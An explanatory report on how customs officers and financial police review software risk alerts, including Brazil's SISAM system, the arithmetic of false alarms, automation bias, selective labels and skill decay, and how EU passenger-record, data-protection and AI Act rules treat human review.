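# Human oversight of automated alerts in customs and financial policing

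## From software alert to officer's decision

Customs services and financial police cannot examine everything that crosses a border or passes through a bank account, so they use software to pick out cases that may need attention. The software compares each declaration, parcel, traveller or payment with rules, lists or past cases, and raises an alert (also called a flag) when something looks wrong. An officer then decides whether to search, question, seize, investigate or let the matter go. The officer's part is usually called human oversight, which suggests that the officer can examine the case and disagree with the software. How far that is true depends on what the procedure lets the officer see, how much time it allows, and what happens if nobody acts.

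### One declaration

In a case from Brazil, an importer described a shipment as tungsten powder but declared it under the tariff code for tungsten carbides. Tungsten powder has its own code. The importer filed the declaration in Siscomex, the national system in which traders register the value, weight, origin and tax treatment of their goods. There are about 10,000 tariff codes, and the code determines the duty and sometimes whether the goods need an import licence.

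Every declaration in Siscomex gets a clearance channel that determines how closely customs will check it. Green means release without any check, yellow a check of the documents, and red a check of documents and goods. Brazil adds a grey channel for suspected fraud. *Aniita* (Coutinho, 2012) reported that Siscomex assigned channels by grouping declarations into batches and comparing each declaration with rules that the central customs office had entered. For example, a rule might send every declaration with a code beginning with 95, the chapter for toys, to red.

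A second program, SISAM, is a machine-learning model that Brazilian customs has used since August 2014. It learns from past declarations instead of following rules, and estimates how likely each new declaration is to contain an error. *Inteligência Artificial no Sistema de Seleção Aduaneira por Aprendizado de Máquina* (Jambeiro Filho, 2015) reproduces its output for the tungsten shipment. SISAM put the probability of a wrong code at 92.46%. It also generated a written explanation: the importer's history made metal powder more likely, the manufacturer regularly sold it to Brazil, and the description fitted it.

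Jambeiro Filho, who designed the system, conceded that the declared code could still be right if the importer had just left the word "carbide" out of the description. The product reference in that description begins with WC, the chemical formula of tungsten carbide. This may be a coincidence, but an officer can ask the importer about it. The generated explanation did not include this detail.

A figure such as 92.46% is a risk score. Many systems turn scores into alerts with a threshold, a fixed value above which the software notifies an officer. SISAM instead color-codes its scores, from blue and green for unusually safe items, through white at 3%, to yellow, orange and red. In practice, the officer's available time then determines the threshold.

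After Siscomex had assigned the channels, officers had a limited time to move declarations to a stricter one before Siscomex released everything still in green. Coutinho's own post handled seven batches a day of 20 to 30 declarations, with half an hour for each batch, or roughly a minute per declaration. Coutinho built ANIITA, the program in which officers now also see SISAM's results, to help them use that time better. It gathers on one screen what officers had previously looked up in several systems.

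The last step is to record the outcome. When an officer finds an error during clearance, the corrected declaration goes back to SISAM, which trains on the difference between the two versions. Violations found only after clearance used to produce no corrected declaration. *How Brazil transformed Customs control through artificial intelligence and other technologies* (Jambeiro Filho, Coutinho and Morgero, 2024) reports that SISAM now learns from those as well. It also uses uninspected declarations to learn what is usual in the trade. When assessing an importer, however, SISAM excludes that importer's own uninspected declarations, because a repeated false statement would otherwise come to look normal.

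Nepal recently built a similar feedback loop. Ansari (2026), in *Nepal Customs launches new automated risk analysis system*, describes software that scores declarations as they arrive, sends officers prioritised recommendations and uses inspection results to adjust its parameters. It runs in six offices that handle nearly 90% of the country's commercial consignments.

### What the officer can do

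An officer facing an alert can release the goods, ask for documents, scan the container, open it, seize the contents or refer the case for prosecution. The later steps on this list do more harm if the trader is innocent. A needless request for an invoice creates some paperwork. Scanning and opening the container cause delay and handling charges, a wrongful seizure can lose the trader an order or put a small firm out of business, and a wrongful referral puts a person under criminal investigation. An alert may therefore be strong enough to justify one step but much too weak to justify the next.

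Some procedures put milder steps before harsher ones. *Comparing Decison Support Tools for Cargo Screening Processes* (2013) describes the search for people hiding in lorries at Calais, where about 900,000 lorries passed in a year and some 0.4% carried hidden passengers. French staff screened every lorry. If a soft-sided one looked suspicious, they tested the air inside for carbon dioxide, and they opened it only if that test was also positive. Brazilian customs takes a similar approach to paperwork. *PNMA* (2025), from Receita Federal, the revenue service that runs customs in Brazil, sets out a programme that begins with a warning and a chance to correct the error without penalty. Harsher measures follow if milder ones fail, and the lenient option is not available where there are signs of fraud.

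Wrongly releasing goods also does harm, and the harm depends on the type of goods. Coutinho separates harm that customs can repair later from harm that it cannot. An auditor can often recover unpaid duty after clearance, but counterfeit goods spread through the country within days and will not be recovered.

### What different software shows

Hand-written rules are the oldest kind of alerting software and the easiest to question. In ANIITA, officers can write a rule that flags a shipment when its gross weight is more than 1.2 times its net weight, or when the importer and the final buyer are different companies. When a declaration matches a rule, a small coloured square appears beside it, and the officer can rest the mouse on the square to see the rule's name. The officer can then see why the alert arose and judge whether the reason applies.

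Rules are often too broad, and they become outdated. Siscomex restricted how its rules could combine fields, so the central office had to write some of them more broadly than it wanted, which sent innocent declarations to inspection. McKinsey's *Using advanced analytics to improve performance in customs agencies* describes an agency whose risk profiles were many years old. Random inspections there found 20 times as many violations as the risk engine had predicted. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from a consultancy that does not name the agency, but it is plausible that outdated profiles miss violations.

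A watchlist match is simpler still. The software compares an identifier with a list, and if it finds a match, the officer must establish whether it is the right person or consignment. Authorities screen passenger name records, which are airlines' booking data on travellers, against such lists and against risk criteria. Officers can also follow up a tip-off this way by entering the number of a suspect bill of lading into ANIITA, which raises an alert when a declaration with that number arrives.

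Learned models such as SISAM can score an item in more than one way. SISAM has one column for the probability of an error and another for the expected return from checking, in reais. If customs values an error at 1,000 reais and SISAM estimates its probability at 10%, the error adds 100 reais to the item's expected return. *GraphFC* (2023), a research model for customs selection, also predicts both a fraud score and the revenue that an inspection would raise. When shipments are ranked by expected return, an expensive one that is probably fine can rank above a cheap one that is almost certainly wrong, so an officer who reads the ranking as a list of likely cheats will misjudge people.

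Other scores rate a type of product rather than a particular consignment. *Pattern Recognition of Illicit E-Waste Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025) proposes a dashboard that gives officials a probability for each product code, based on how closely trade in that product resembles trade in waste. A high probability gives officials a reason to look at that type of goods, but it is poor grounds for suspecting any one importer.

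Written explanations seem to have affected whether officers used SISAM at all. In *Brazil's new integrated risk management solutions*, Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho (2018) recall that the first demonstrations met more resistance than excitement, although tests had already gone well, and that attitudes changed once officers received explanations. These are the builders' recollections of how officers came to accept the system, and they do not show whether the explanations helped officers tell good suggestions from bad ones.

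Image detectors typically mark the suspicious part of a scan or attach a short finding to it. Brazil's AJNA uses a neural network on container X-rays and can detect cargo in containers that should be empty. For parcels and luggage, Jambeiro Filho and colleagues describe trials in which officers type a question to Google's Gemini model, such as whether a bag contains drugs. By October 2024 they had tested only searches for particular items, and not yet the harder question of whether the contents match the declared description. An officer can check a marked image by eye, which is not possible with a bare probability, though people also misread scans.

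### Who decides

The officers who receive these alerts do different jobs. Targeting analysts work at a screen and choose which documents and goods customs inspectors will examine. Financial police, such as Italy's Guardia di Finanza (a military force under the economy ministry), investigate tax fraud, smuggling and money laundering over months or years. They also receive leads that began as alerts in a bank's monitoring software. When the bank suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, it files a suspicious transaction report with the national financial intelligence unit, which analyses these reports and passes some of them to the police.

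Authority can be divided between officer and software in three ways, and a single Brazilian declaration may meet all of them within the hour.

In Siscomex's green channel, the software's decision to release goods stands unless an officer intervenes. In the procedure Coutinho described, officers could move a declaration from green to red but never from red to green, even if they could see that a rule had wrongly flagged it.

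ANIITA's alerts are recommendations, and the officer makes the decision. Coutinho stresses that ANIITA never moves a declaration by itself, because a badly written rule would then swamp the inspectors. To redirect a declaration, the officer drags it to another channel and types a reason. These reasons give a rough view of how officers use the advice. Jambeiro Filho reports that 31.62% of the reasons named SISAM in a sample of 7,201 declarations that officers redirected in April and May 2015. Redirections to the red channel led to a corrected declaration 75% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for Siscomex's own rules.

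Many corrections are trivial, such as a change of legal representative. Jambeiro Filho credits the result of the comparison to officers using the system, not to the system alone. The sample also leaves out every suggestion that officers looked at and dismissed, so it cannot show whether they dismissed the right ones.

The third possibility is that the software only ranks the queue, as SISAM's table does when an officer sorts it by expected return and starts at the top. Every case stays on the list, and the officer may open any of them. But officers who select declarations can face more than 10,000 items a day, and Jambeiro Filho estimates that they have time to redirect about 1%, so the ranking determines which items they redirect.

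He tested SISAM on 624,517 items that officers had already inspected, 6,007 of which had a wrong tariff code. He then counted how many of these errors an officer would find by working down SISAM's ranking from the top.

| Share of items checked | Share of wrong codes found |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 96% |

Checking the top 1% of the list finds 22 times as many errors as checking 1% at random, but it still misses 78% of all errors. The ranking can also misplace whole groups of goods. For missing import licences, the share of errors found almost stopped rising between 10% and 15% of the list and then jumped, a pattern that an officer who stopped at 10% could not have seen. Jambeiro Filho concluded that SISAM was scoring either one group of goods too low or another too high, perhaps because it was slow to adapt to changes in the law.

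Such mistakes tend to last, because a case that nobody inspects produces no result to train the model on. The remedy is to inspect some cases that the software rates as safe. *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (2017) recommends this for border biosecurity, so that the authorities notice when the risk in a low-risk group changes. SISAM's designers wrote an automatic mode that selects items at random, with a higher chance for those with a higher expected return, partly to stop importers from learning how to avoid inspection. This mode was not in use in 2015.

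Jambeiro Filho and colleagues write of Brazil's AI systems that "all decisions made by these systems are reviewed". This is easy to accept when an officer redirects a declaration on SISAM's advice, but it is hard to see what review could mean for an item far down the list. The difficulty grows with volume. Brazil registered 2,585,378 import declarations in 2022, according to Receita Federal's *Balanço Aduaneiro 2022*, and Yuge (2026), in *Entenda o novo impacto da IA da Receita Federal em compras internacionais*, reports a plan to automate the analysis of more than 200 million parcels a year.

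### Words for what goes wrong

Several terms in this field have exact meanings that everyday speech blurs.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, flag | A notice from software that a case may need an officer's attention | A smoke alarm sounds |
| Risk score | A number for how likely, or how costly, a violation is | A forecast gives a 70% chance of rain |
| Base rate | The share of all cases, flagged or not, that involve a violation | In a certain town it rains one day in five |
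| False positive | An alert on a case in which there is no violation | The smoke alarm sounds over burnt toast |
| Precision | The share of alerts that turn out to be correct | One smoke alarm in ten means a fire |
| Override | A decision that departs from what the software recommended | A driver leaves the satnav's route because the road ahead floods |
| Automation bias | Accepting a system's output, or its silence, without enough checking | A driver changes lane without looking because the blind-spot light is off |
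| Under-reliance | Ignoring or discounting a system's output when following it would have been better | A tenant assumes burnt toast and stays in bed during a fire |
| Nominal review | A human check that exists on paper but does not examine the case | A customer ticks "I have read the terms" without opening them |

The same officer can show both automation bias and under-reliance in one morning. With a minute per declaration, it is natural to pass over those the software has not flagged, and also to dismiss an alert from a rule that was wrong all last week. Dismissing an alert is good judgement if the goods are lawful and under-reliance if they are not, so an override alone does not show which occurred. The officer has to decide before knowing whether the goods are lawful, with little to go on except how often alerts of that kind have been right.

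## What probability says about checking alerts

How often an alert is right depends on how good the software is and how rare violations are. In an invented example, a customs office receives 100,000 declarations, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its software flags 80% of the fraudulent declarations and 5% of the honest ones.

### One hundred thousand declarations

The software flags 800 of the 1,000 fraudulent declarations and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. The officers therefore receive 5,750 alerts, of which only about 14% are correct. The software wrongly flags just one honest declaration in 20, but there are so many honest declarations that the false alerts far outnumber the correct ones.

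The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before any alert, the odds that a declaration is fraudulent are 1 to 99. An alert is 16 times as likely on a fraudulent declaration as on an honest one (80% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 16 to 99, which is again a probability of about 14%.

A base rate of 1% is plausible, though perhaps low. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, used records from three African countries whose customs services had inspected nearly all imports. The shares of illicit imports were 1.64%, 4.12% and 8.16%. At these rates, the software in the example would have a precision of about 21%, 41% and 59%. Its precision would be about 6% for the lorries at Calais, of which about 0.4% carried hidden passengers. Precision at one border post is therefore a poor guide to precision at another, even if both use the same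 software.

Reviewing alerts, however carefully, cannot find the other 200 frauds, because they are among the 94,250 unflagged declarations, about one in every 470. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the same limit for food benefits in the United States. When the software flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, checking only the flagged cases met the study's target in 17 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raised the number to 25. The simulation also assumes that 80% of flags are correct, compared with 14% in the customs example, so its reviewers would face a much smaller share of false alarms.

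### What the officer adds

Suppose an officer spends 20 minutes on each alert and then either releases the goods or holds and opens them. The officer judges 90% of both fraudulent and honest declarations correctly. The office then holds 720 fraudulent consignments and 495 honest ones, so about 59% of its holds are correct. The review spares 4,455 honest traders, but the officer also releases 80 frauds that the software had flagged.

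Checking the alerts has taken about 1,917 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Under that pressure, officers may start to approve or dismiss alerts without reading them.

| What officers do with the 5,750 alerts | Frauds held | Honest consignments held | Precision of actions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read all | 720 | 495 | 59% | 1,917 |
| Read half, approve the rest unread | 760 | about 2,723 | 22% | 958 |
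| Read half, dismiss the rest unread | 360 | about 248 | 59% | 958 |
| Approve all unread | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 0 |

Approving half the alerts unread catches 40 more frauds than reading them all, and takes half the time. The extra 40 are frauds that a careful officer would have released by mistake. A head office that counts only the frauds found would see an improvement, but about 2,228 more honest traders would have their goods held, or 56 for each additional fraud. Dismissing half the alerts unread halves the number of frauds found but leaves precision at 59%, so a head office that watches only precision would not notice the drop.

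The share of alerts that officers override is no better a measure. The careful officer acts on 21% of alerts and overrides the rest. An officer who picked 21% of them at random would have the same override rate, but would hold only 169 frauds, along with 1,046 honest consignments. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate two kinds of loss. One comes from following the software too often or too rarely when it disagrees with one's own judgement, and the other from following it on the wrong occasions.

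### When officer and software make the same mistakes

The 59% figure is based on the assumption that the officer judges flagged declarations as well as any others, which may be too optimistic. The system usually flags an honest declaration because something about it is odd, such as a new company buying from an unusual supplier, and the same oddity can mislead the officer.

Suppose the officer still judges 90% of all honest declarations correctly, but only 70% of the flagged ones. The office then holds 1,485 honest consignments instead of 495, and precision falls to 33%. At worst, the officer misjudges every honest declaration that the software flagged. The officer could still be 90% accurate overall, because an officer with that accuracy who read all 99,000 honest declarations would misjudge 9,900, and those could include all 4,950 false alerts. The review would then remove no false alerts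 and still release 80 frauds.

Shared mistakes also limit what an officer could find among the unflagged declarations. The officer misses 100 of the 1,000 frauds. If these misses are spread evenly, an officer who read every unflagged declaration would find 180 of the 200 frauds there. If the software also missed all 100, the officer would find only 100 of the 200.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a diagnostic model are wrong on the same cases before they adopt the model. In its worked example, which uses invented figures, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The paper also cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 separately written versions of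 a program failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

Measuring the overlap takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. For the larger audit, a customs service would need 20,000 declarations whose true status it knew.

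Overlap can also make an officer too confident. If the software flags a declaration because the importer is new, an officer who then notices that the importer is new may count this as a second reason for suspicion. In the worked example, an officer who did this would put the probability of fraud at 59% when it was still 14%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. In the paper's model, weak software that shares some of the person's evidence can lead to worse decisions than no software at all. This is a mathematical result, so it shows that the harm is possible but not how common it is.

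When the evidence really is separate, however, the combination can be worth far more than either part. An alert alone means a 14% chance of fraud, and the officer's suspicion alone would mean about 8%, but both together mean 59%. The gain also shows in the total number of mistakes, counting missed frauds and wrongly held goods alike:

- Acting on every alert produces 5,150 mistakes.
- An officer who read all 100,000 declarations without software would make 10,000.
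- Acting only when software and officer agree produces 775.
- Releasing everything without a look produces 1,000.

By this count, only the rule that requires agreement beats doing nothing. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, also note that such a rule can beat human judgement alone when the thing being detected is rare. In seven clinical case studies, they found what they call a dominance trap, in which people correct the software less when it is much more accurate than they are, and the combination may no longer beat the software alone.

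### When following the software is reasonable

Counting all mistakes alike is rarely right, because a missed fraud and a needless inspection do different amounts of harm. If a needless inspection does 1 unit of harm, a missed fraud does *k* units, and the probability of fraud is *p*, then the expected harm is *pk* from releasing the goods and 1 − *p* from holding them. Holding is better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*).

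If *k* = 20, the threshold is about 5%. An unread alert has a 14% probability of being fraud, which is enough to justify an inspection. If the officer reads the file and finds it harmless, the probability falls to 1.8%, because 80 of the 4,535 alerts the officer dismisses are frauds. The officer should then release the goods. Reading the file can therefore change the decision, and may be worth the time.

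If the danger is a weapon or radioactive material and *k* is 100, the threshold falls to 1%, and even an alert that the officer finds harmless is more likely than that to be correct. Reading the file cannot change the decision, so it is reasonable to approve every alert unread. When a seizure harms an honest trader as much as a missed fraud harms the state, the threshold is 50%, and an unread alert is never enough to justify the seizure.

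Relying on the absence of an alert can be reasonable too. In the example, only 1.9% of the unflagged declarations that the officer finds suspicious are fraudulent. The outcome of a case therefore doesn't show whether someone relied too much on the software. Guo and colleagues compare the person's behaviour with what a rational decision-maker would have done with the same information. By that standard, an officer may follow a false alert without automation bias.

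*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) applies signal detection theory, in which a person acts on a case when a noisy reading exceeds a threshold. An alert should lower that threshold and the absence of one should raise it, and the shift should be larger the better the software is compared with the person. In the paper's experiment with 60 students, those who were weak judges but had a strong aid scored 2.0 on a scale of detection ability. The aid alone would have scored 2.3, so they would have done better to follow it. But these students could only look at the length of a rectangle, whereas an officer can phone the importer and learn something the software had no access to.

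### Results exist only for inspected cases

The arithmetic so far assumes we know which declarations are fraudulent, but a real office knows much less. If it learns the truth only about the goods it opens, the careful officer gets results for 1,215 declarations and none for the other 98,785, which include 280 frauds. The office can calculate that 59% of its actions were correct, but not that the software catches 80% of frauds, because its records would look almost the same if the software had missed 2,000 frauds instead of 200.

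This is known as the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if the judge releases that person. In card and bank payments, as *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) explains, nobody gets to verify the payments that a system classifies as fraud, whereas those it lets through eventually prove to be fraudulent or not. False alarms are therefore hard to identify in payment systems, while in customs it is the missed frauds that are hard to identify.

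Software that trains on such results learns from cases it selected itself. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. The simulations suggest that the insurer's model can stay wrong no matter how many claims the insurer investigates.

Kim and colleagues could test this on real customs data because the three countries had inspected nearly everything. They replayed several years of trade with inspections limited to 10% of imports, hid the results for goods that a given strategy would not have selected, and retrained the model every week. In one country, always inspecting the goods the model rated most suspicious ended up raising only 16% of the revenue that perfect selection would have raised. When a tenth of the inspections went to random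 goods instead, the figure was 57%. The countries supplying some goods had changed quickly there, and the model was no longer receiving inspection results that would have corrected it. In the other two countries the difference was less than two percentage points, so the harm from leaving out random inspections seems to depend on how the trade changes.

Statistical correction is of limited help. The usual method gives more weight to inspected cases that resemble uninspected ones, so it cannot correct for a type of goods that officers never inspect. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard methods often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. Officers usually know things that the data leave out. If an officer opens a container because of fresh paint around the door,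 the record includes the inspection but not the paint. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers this situation and obtains only partial identification, meaning that the data narrow the answer to a range.

### How lost skill affects detection

The officer's 90% accuracy has so far stayed fixed, but checking is a skill that needs practice, and good software can take the practice away. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model the consequences. The probability of missing a violation is

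Φ(*a* − *b*√*I*)

where *I* is the total evidence available. It is the sum of baseline evidence that people without special training could use, the evidence that human skill adds, and the evidence from the automated checker. The number *b* is the size of the violation, and a larger one is easier to detect.

The formula is easier to understand if we think of all the evidence on a case as one suspicion score. Honest cases have scores scattered around zero, and cases with a violation have scores scattered around *b*√*I*. Officers act on any score above *a*. With *a* = 1.645, they act on 5% of honest cases. They miss a violation when its score falls below *a*, and the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, gives the probability of a miss.

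In this illustrative example, *b* is 1 and the checker contributes 5 units of evidence. Human skill and baseline evidence together contribute 4 units at first, but this later decays to 1. These numbers do not describe any actual customs service.

| Human and baseline evidence | Violations missed with the checker | Violations missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 9% | about 36% |
| 1 | about 21% | about 74% |

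The loss of skill raises misses by 12 percentage points while the checker works and by 38 without it. An office that tests its officers only with the software running will therefore greatly underestimate how much skill they have lost. It will discover the full loss during an outage, or when smugglers adopt a method that the software cannot detect.

Gan and Gan also examine how much skill an organisation would choose to maintain if practice costs money. Extra skill is less useful while a better checker is working, so the organisation pays for less of it. In their simulation, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation, compared with 86.8% for the one with the weakest checker. At the start of an interruption, it detects only 21.5%, compared with 75.0%. The organisation finds the extra practice too expensive even after accounting for the full harm of undetected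 errors.

These figures also come from illustrative inputs, and the model assumes that the sources of evidence are independent. If the officer and the software share evidence, adding their contributions overstates what they can detect together. The closest observation Gan and Gan cite comes from medicine, where the detection rate in colonoscopies performed without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics introduced AI. That study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

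An office that loses its checker can compensate quickly by acting on weaker suspicions. If it accepts false alarms on 20% of honest cases instead of 5%, the miss rate in the table's worst case falls from 74% to 44%, but four times as many honest traders have their goods held. Rebuilding skill takes longer. If officers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to work, the office must start the interruption with 37% more skill than it needs.

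## What the law requires of the officer and the agency

Approving alerts without reading them can be unlawful even when it makes statistical sense. European law requires a person to check every software match on an air passenger. It has no equivalent rule for goods, and its new rules on artificial intelligence do not cover most customs software. An officer's legal duties therefore depend less on how good the software is than on whether the alert concerns a traveller, a suspect or a consignment.

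### Passenger matches

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016, which member states must write into their own law, requires airlines to send booking data to a passenger information unit in each state. The unit compares the data with databases and with criteria fixed in advance to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Under Article 6(5), staff must review each positive match individually, "by non-automated means", to see whether the police or another authority needs to act. Under Article 7(6), the authority that receives the match may not base a decision solely on the automated processing if the decision has adverse legal effects on a person or significantly affects them.

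Neither article describes what the reviewer has to do, so an officer who glances at a screen for two seconds could claim to have complied. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed that gap in June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the Belgian law implementing the directive. The Court upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it strictly.

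On that reading, reviewers need clear and objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in one of the listed crimes and whether the automated processing discriminated. The Court gave the substantial number of false matches as a reason. It also wanted uniform practice within each unit, so that a passenger's treatment would not depend on who was on duty. The unit must document its processing, including the human review, so that it and its supervisors can verify that the work was lawful.

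The Court also held that when the reviewer and the software disagree, the receiving authority must take the human result into account and, "where appropriate", prefer it, which leaves the authority some discretion. However, the unit may pass on an automated match only after a person has reviewed it, so a match that the reviewer rejects should never reach the police. The preference for the human result probably matters most when a reviewer has doubts about a match but still passes it on.

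In the most restrictive part of its ruling, the Court excluded self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review. It relied on the word "pre-determined" in the directive's description of the criteria. It also reasoned that nobody may be able to tell why such a system produced a match, which would make the human check pointless and leave the passenger unable to challenge the result. A model that retrains itself on inspection results, as Brazil's SISAM does, would be hard to defend for use on European passenger data unless people approved the changes.

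Passengers have no right to see the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

All these duties concern positive matches. Nobody has to review the passengers whom the software passed over.

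### When a signature is not a review

For other alerts about people, the main protection is general data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. For criminal investigations, Article 11 of the separate Law Enforcement Directive requires states to prohibit such solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to human intervention.

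Both laws protect human beings, so a limited company whose container customs holds cannot invoke either of them. A sole trader can.

A decision is still "solely" automated if an officer routinely approves the software's alerts without influencing the result, according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines are not binding, but the Court of Justice has since gone further in one respect.

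In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank had refused a loan after a German credit agency, SCHUFA, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score and received only general information. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that only the bank had made a decision. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also worried that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

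*SCHUFA* concerned a private lender and the GDPR, so whether the ruling covers an officer who nearly always follows a flag is a matter of inference. An officer who acts on 98 of every 100 flags, for example, would fit the pattern in that case. The Court also looked at what happened to the applicant rather than at whose name was on the refusal. Both points favour extending the ruling.

One difficulty is judging how seriously an action affects the person. A seizure or a referral for prosecution is comparable to refusing a loan, but opening a parcel and sending it on an hour later hardly is.

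A customs agency often both produces the score and acts on it. This avoids the kind of gap that worried the Court, since the same agency owes the explanation either way. But the agency gains little, because the authorities' test of genuine involvement applies directly to its officer. The gap returns when an alert passes between institutions, for example from a bank to a financial intelligence unit and on to the police.

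A high rate of agreement also does not by itself show whether an officer is checking the alerts properly. If 98% of the software's alerts are correct, a diligent officer will confirm about as many as an idle one. In the earlier customs example, where only 14% were correct, an officer who followed nearly all of them could not have been checking properly. The *SCHUFA* test would apply to diligent and idle officers alike, which is defensible because the person affected has the same interest in learning about a decisive score and contesting it in either case.

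This reasoning probably applies to an officer who nearly always follows the flag, if the consequence is serious and falls on an individual. The practice could still be legal, but the agency would need a law that authorises it and contains safeguards, and under the GDPR it would have to give the person an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court held that such an explanation must intelligibly describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so a formula alone is not enough. Customs may be able to withhold some of this, since the EU's new customs code allows authorities to restrict people's data rights where disclosure would jeopardise risk analysis.

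Data protection law offers no protection when an officer wrongly releases goods because the software raised no alert. The importer has no reason to complain, and nobody else has a right to an explanation.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which for stand-alone software means systems with a use listed in Annex III of the Act.

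Article 14 requires the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

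Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the agency that uses the system, to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These articles require awareness and means, but not results. Neither sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, so an officer who knows about automation bias may still approve an alert a minute. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), criticise the Act for placing the awareness duty on suppliers, when much of the bias comes from the setting in which people work. They also doubt that anyone could enforce this duty. The Act has one firmer rule, which requires two people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification (such as recognising a face in a crowd) before anyone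 acts on it. But the legislature can waive this rule by law for policing and border control where it considers the rule disproportionate.

The Act used to require everyone who supplies or uses AI to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, weakened this general training duty, so they now need only "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

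The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules because neither the technical standards nor the national supervisory bodies were ready. The rules for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

Some agencies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it, and the assessment must cover how they will organise human oversight. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Agencies must send the results to the supervisory authority, which will then at least know what kind of human review they planned.

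### One tool on either side of the line

Much customs software will never have to meet these requirements. Annex III covers several uses of AI in law enforcement, including profiling people while detecting or investigating crime. Recital 59, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes from this class systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities, and for the administrative work of financial intelligence units analysing information under anti-money-laundering law.

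A hypothetical customs service has a tool that scores parcels from abroad. Officers use it to find parcels with a suspiciously low declared value and collect the missing duty. This is administrative work, so the law-enforcement class does not apply. The service's criminal investigators then want the tool to rank parcel recipients as possible drug dealers. If the tool is also intended for that use, it is high-risk because it profiles people to detect crime, even though the data and most of the code may be the same for both uses.

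The supplier's stated purpose normally determines a system's risk class. Under Article 25, however, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties, as an agency would if it bought a tool meant for parcels and used it on suspects.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make a similar distinction. In one example, a risk management system that estimates whether goods comply with rules such as those on food or product safety falls outside the law-enforcement class. It becomes high-risk if customs also uses it to detect criminal offences and that use matches one of those listed. For bodies with mixed powers, the classification therefore depends on the task rather than the institution. Italy's Guardia di Finanza could find that the same tool is exempt in a tax audit and high-risk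 in a criminal investigation.

Software that detects money laundering is harder to classify. Under the draft, a system that detects suspicious patterns in transactions is not high-risk, even if someone can later link the transactions to people. It becomes high-risk if it also uses personal data, such as names and account numbers, to profile individuals and assesses their characteristics. Almost all payment systems contain names and account numbers, so the classification will depend largely on what counts as assessing a person.

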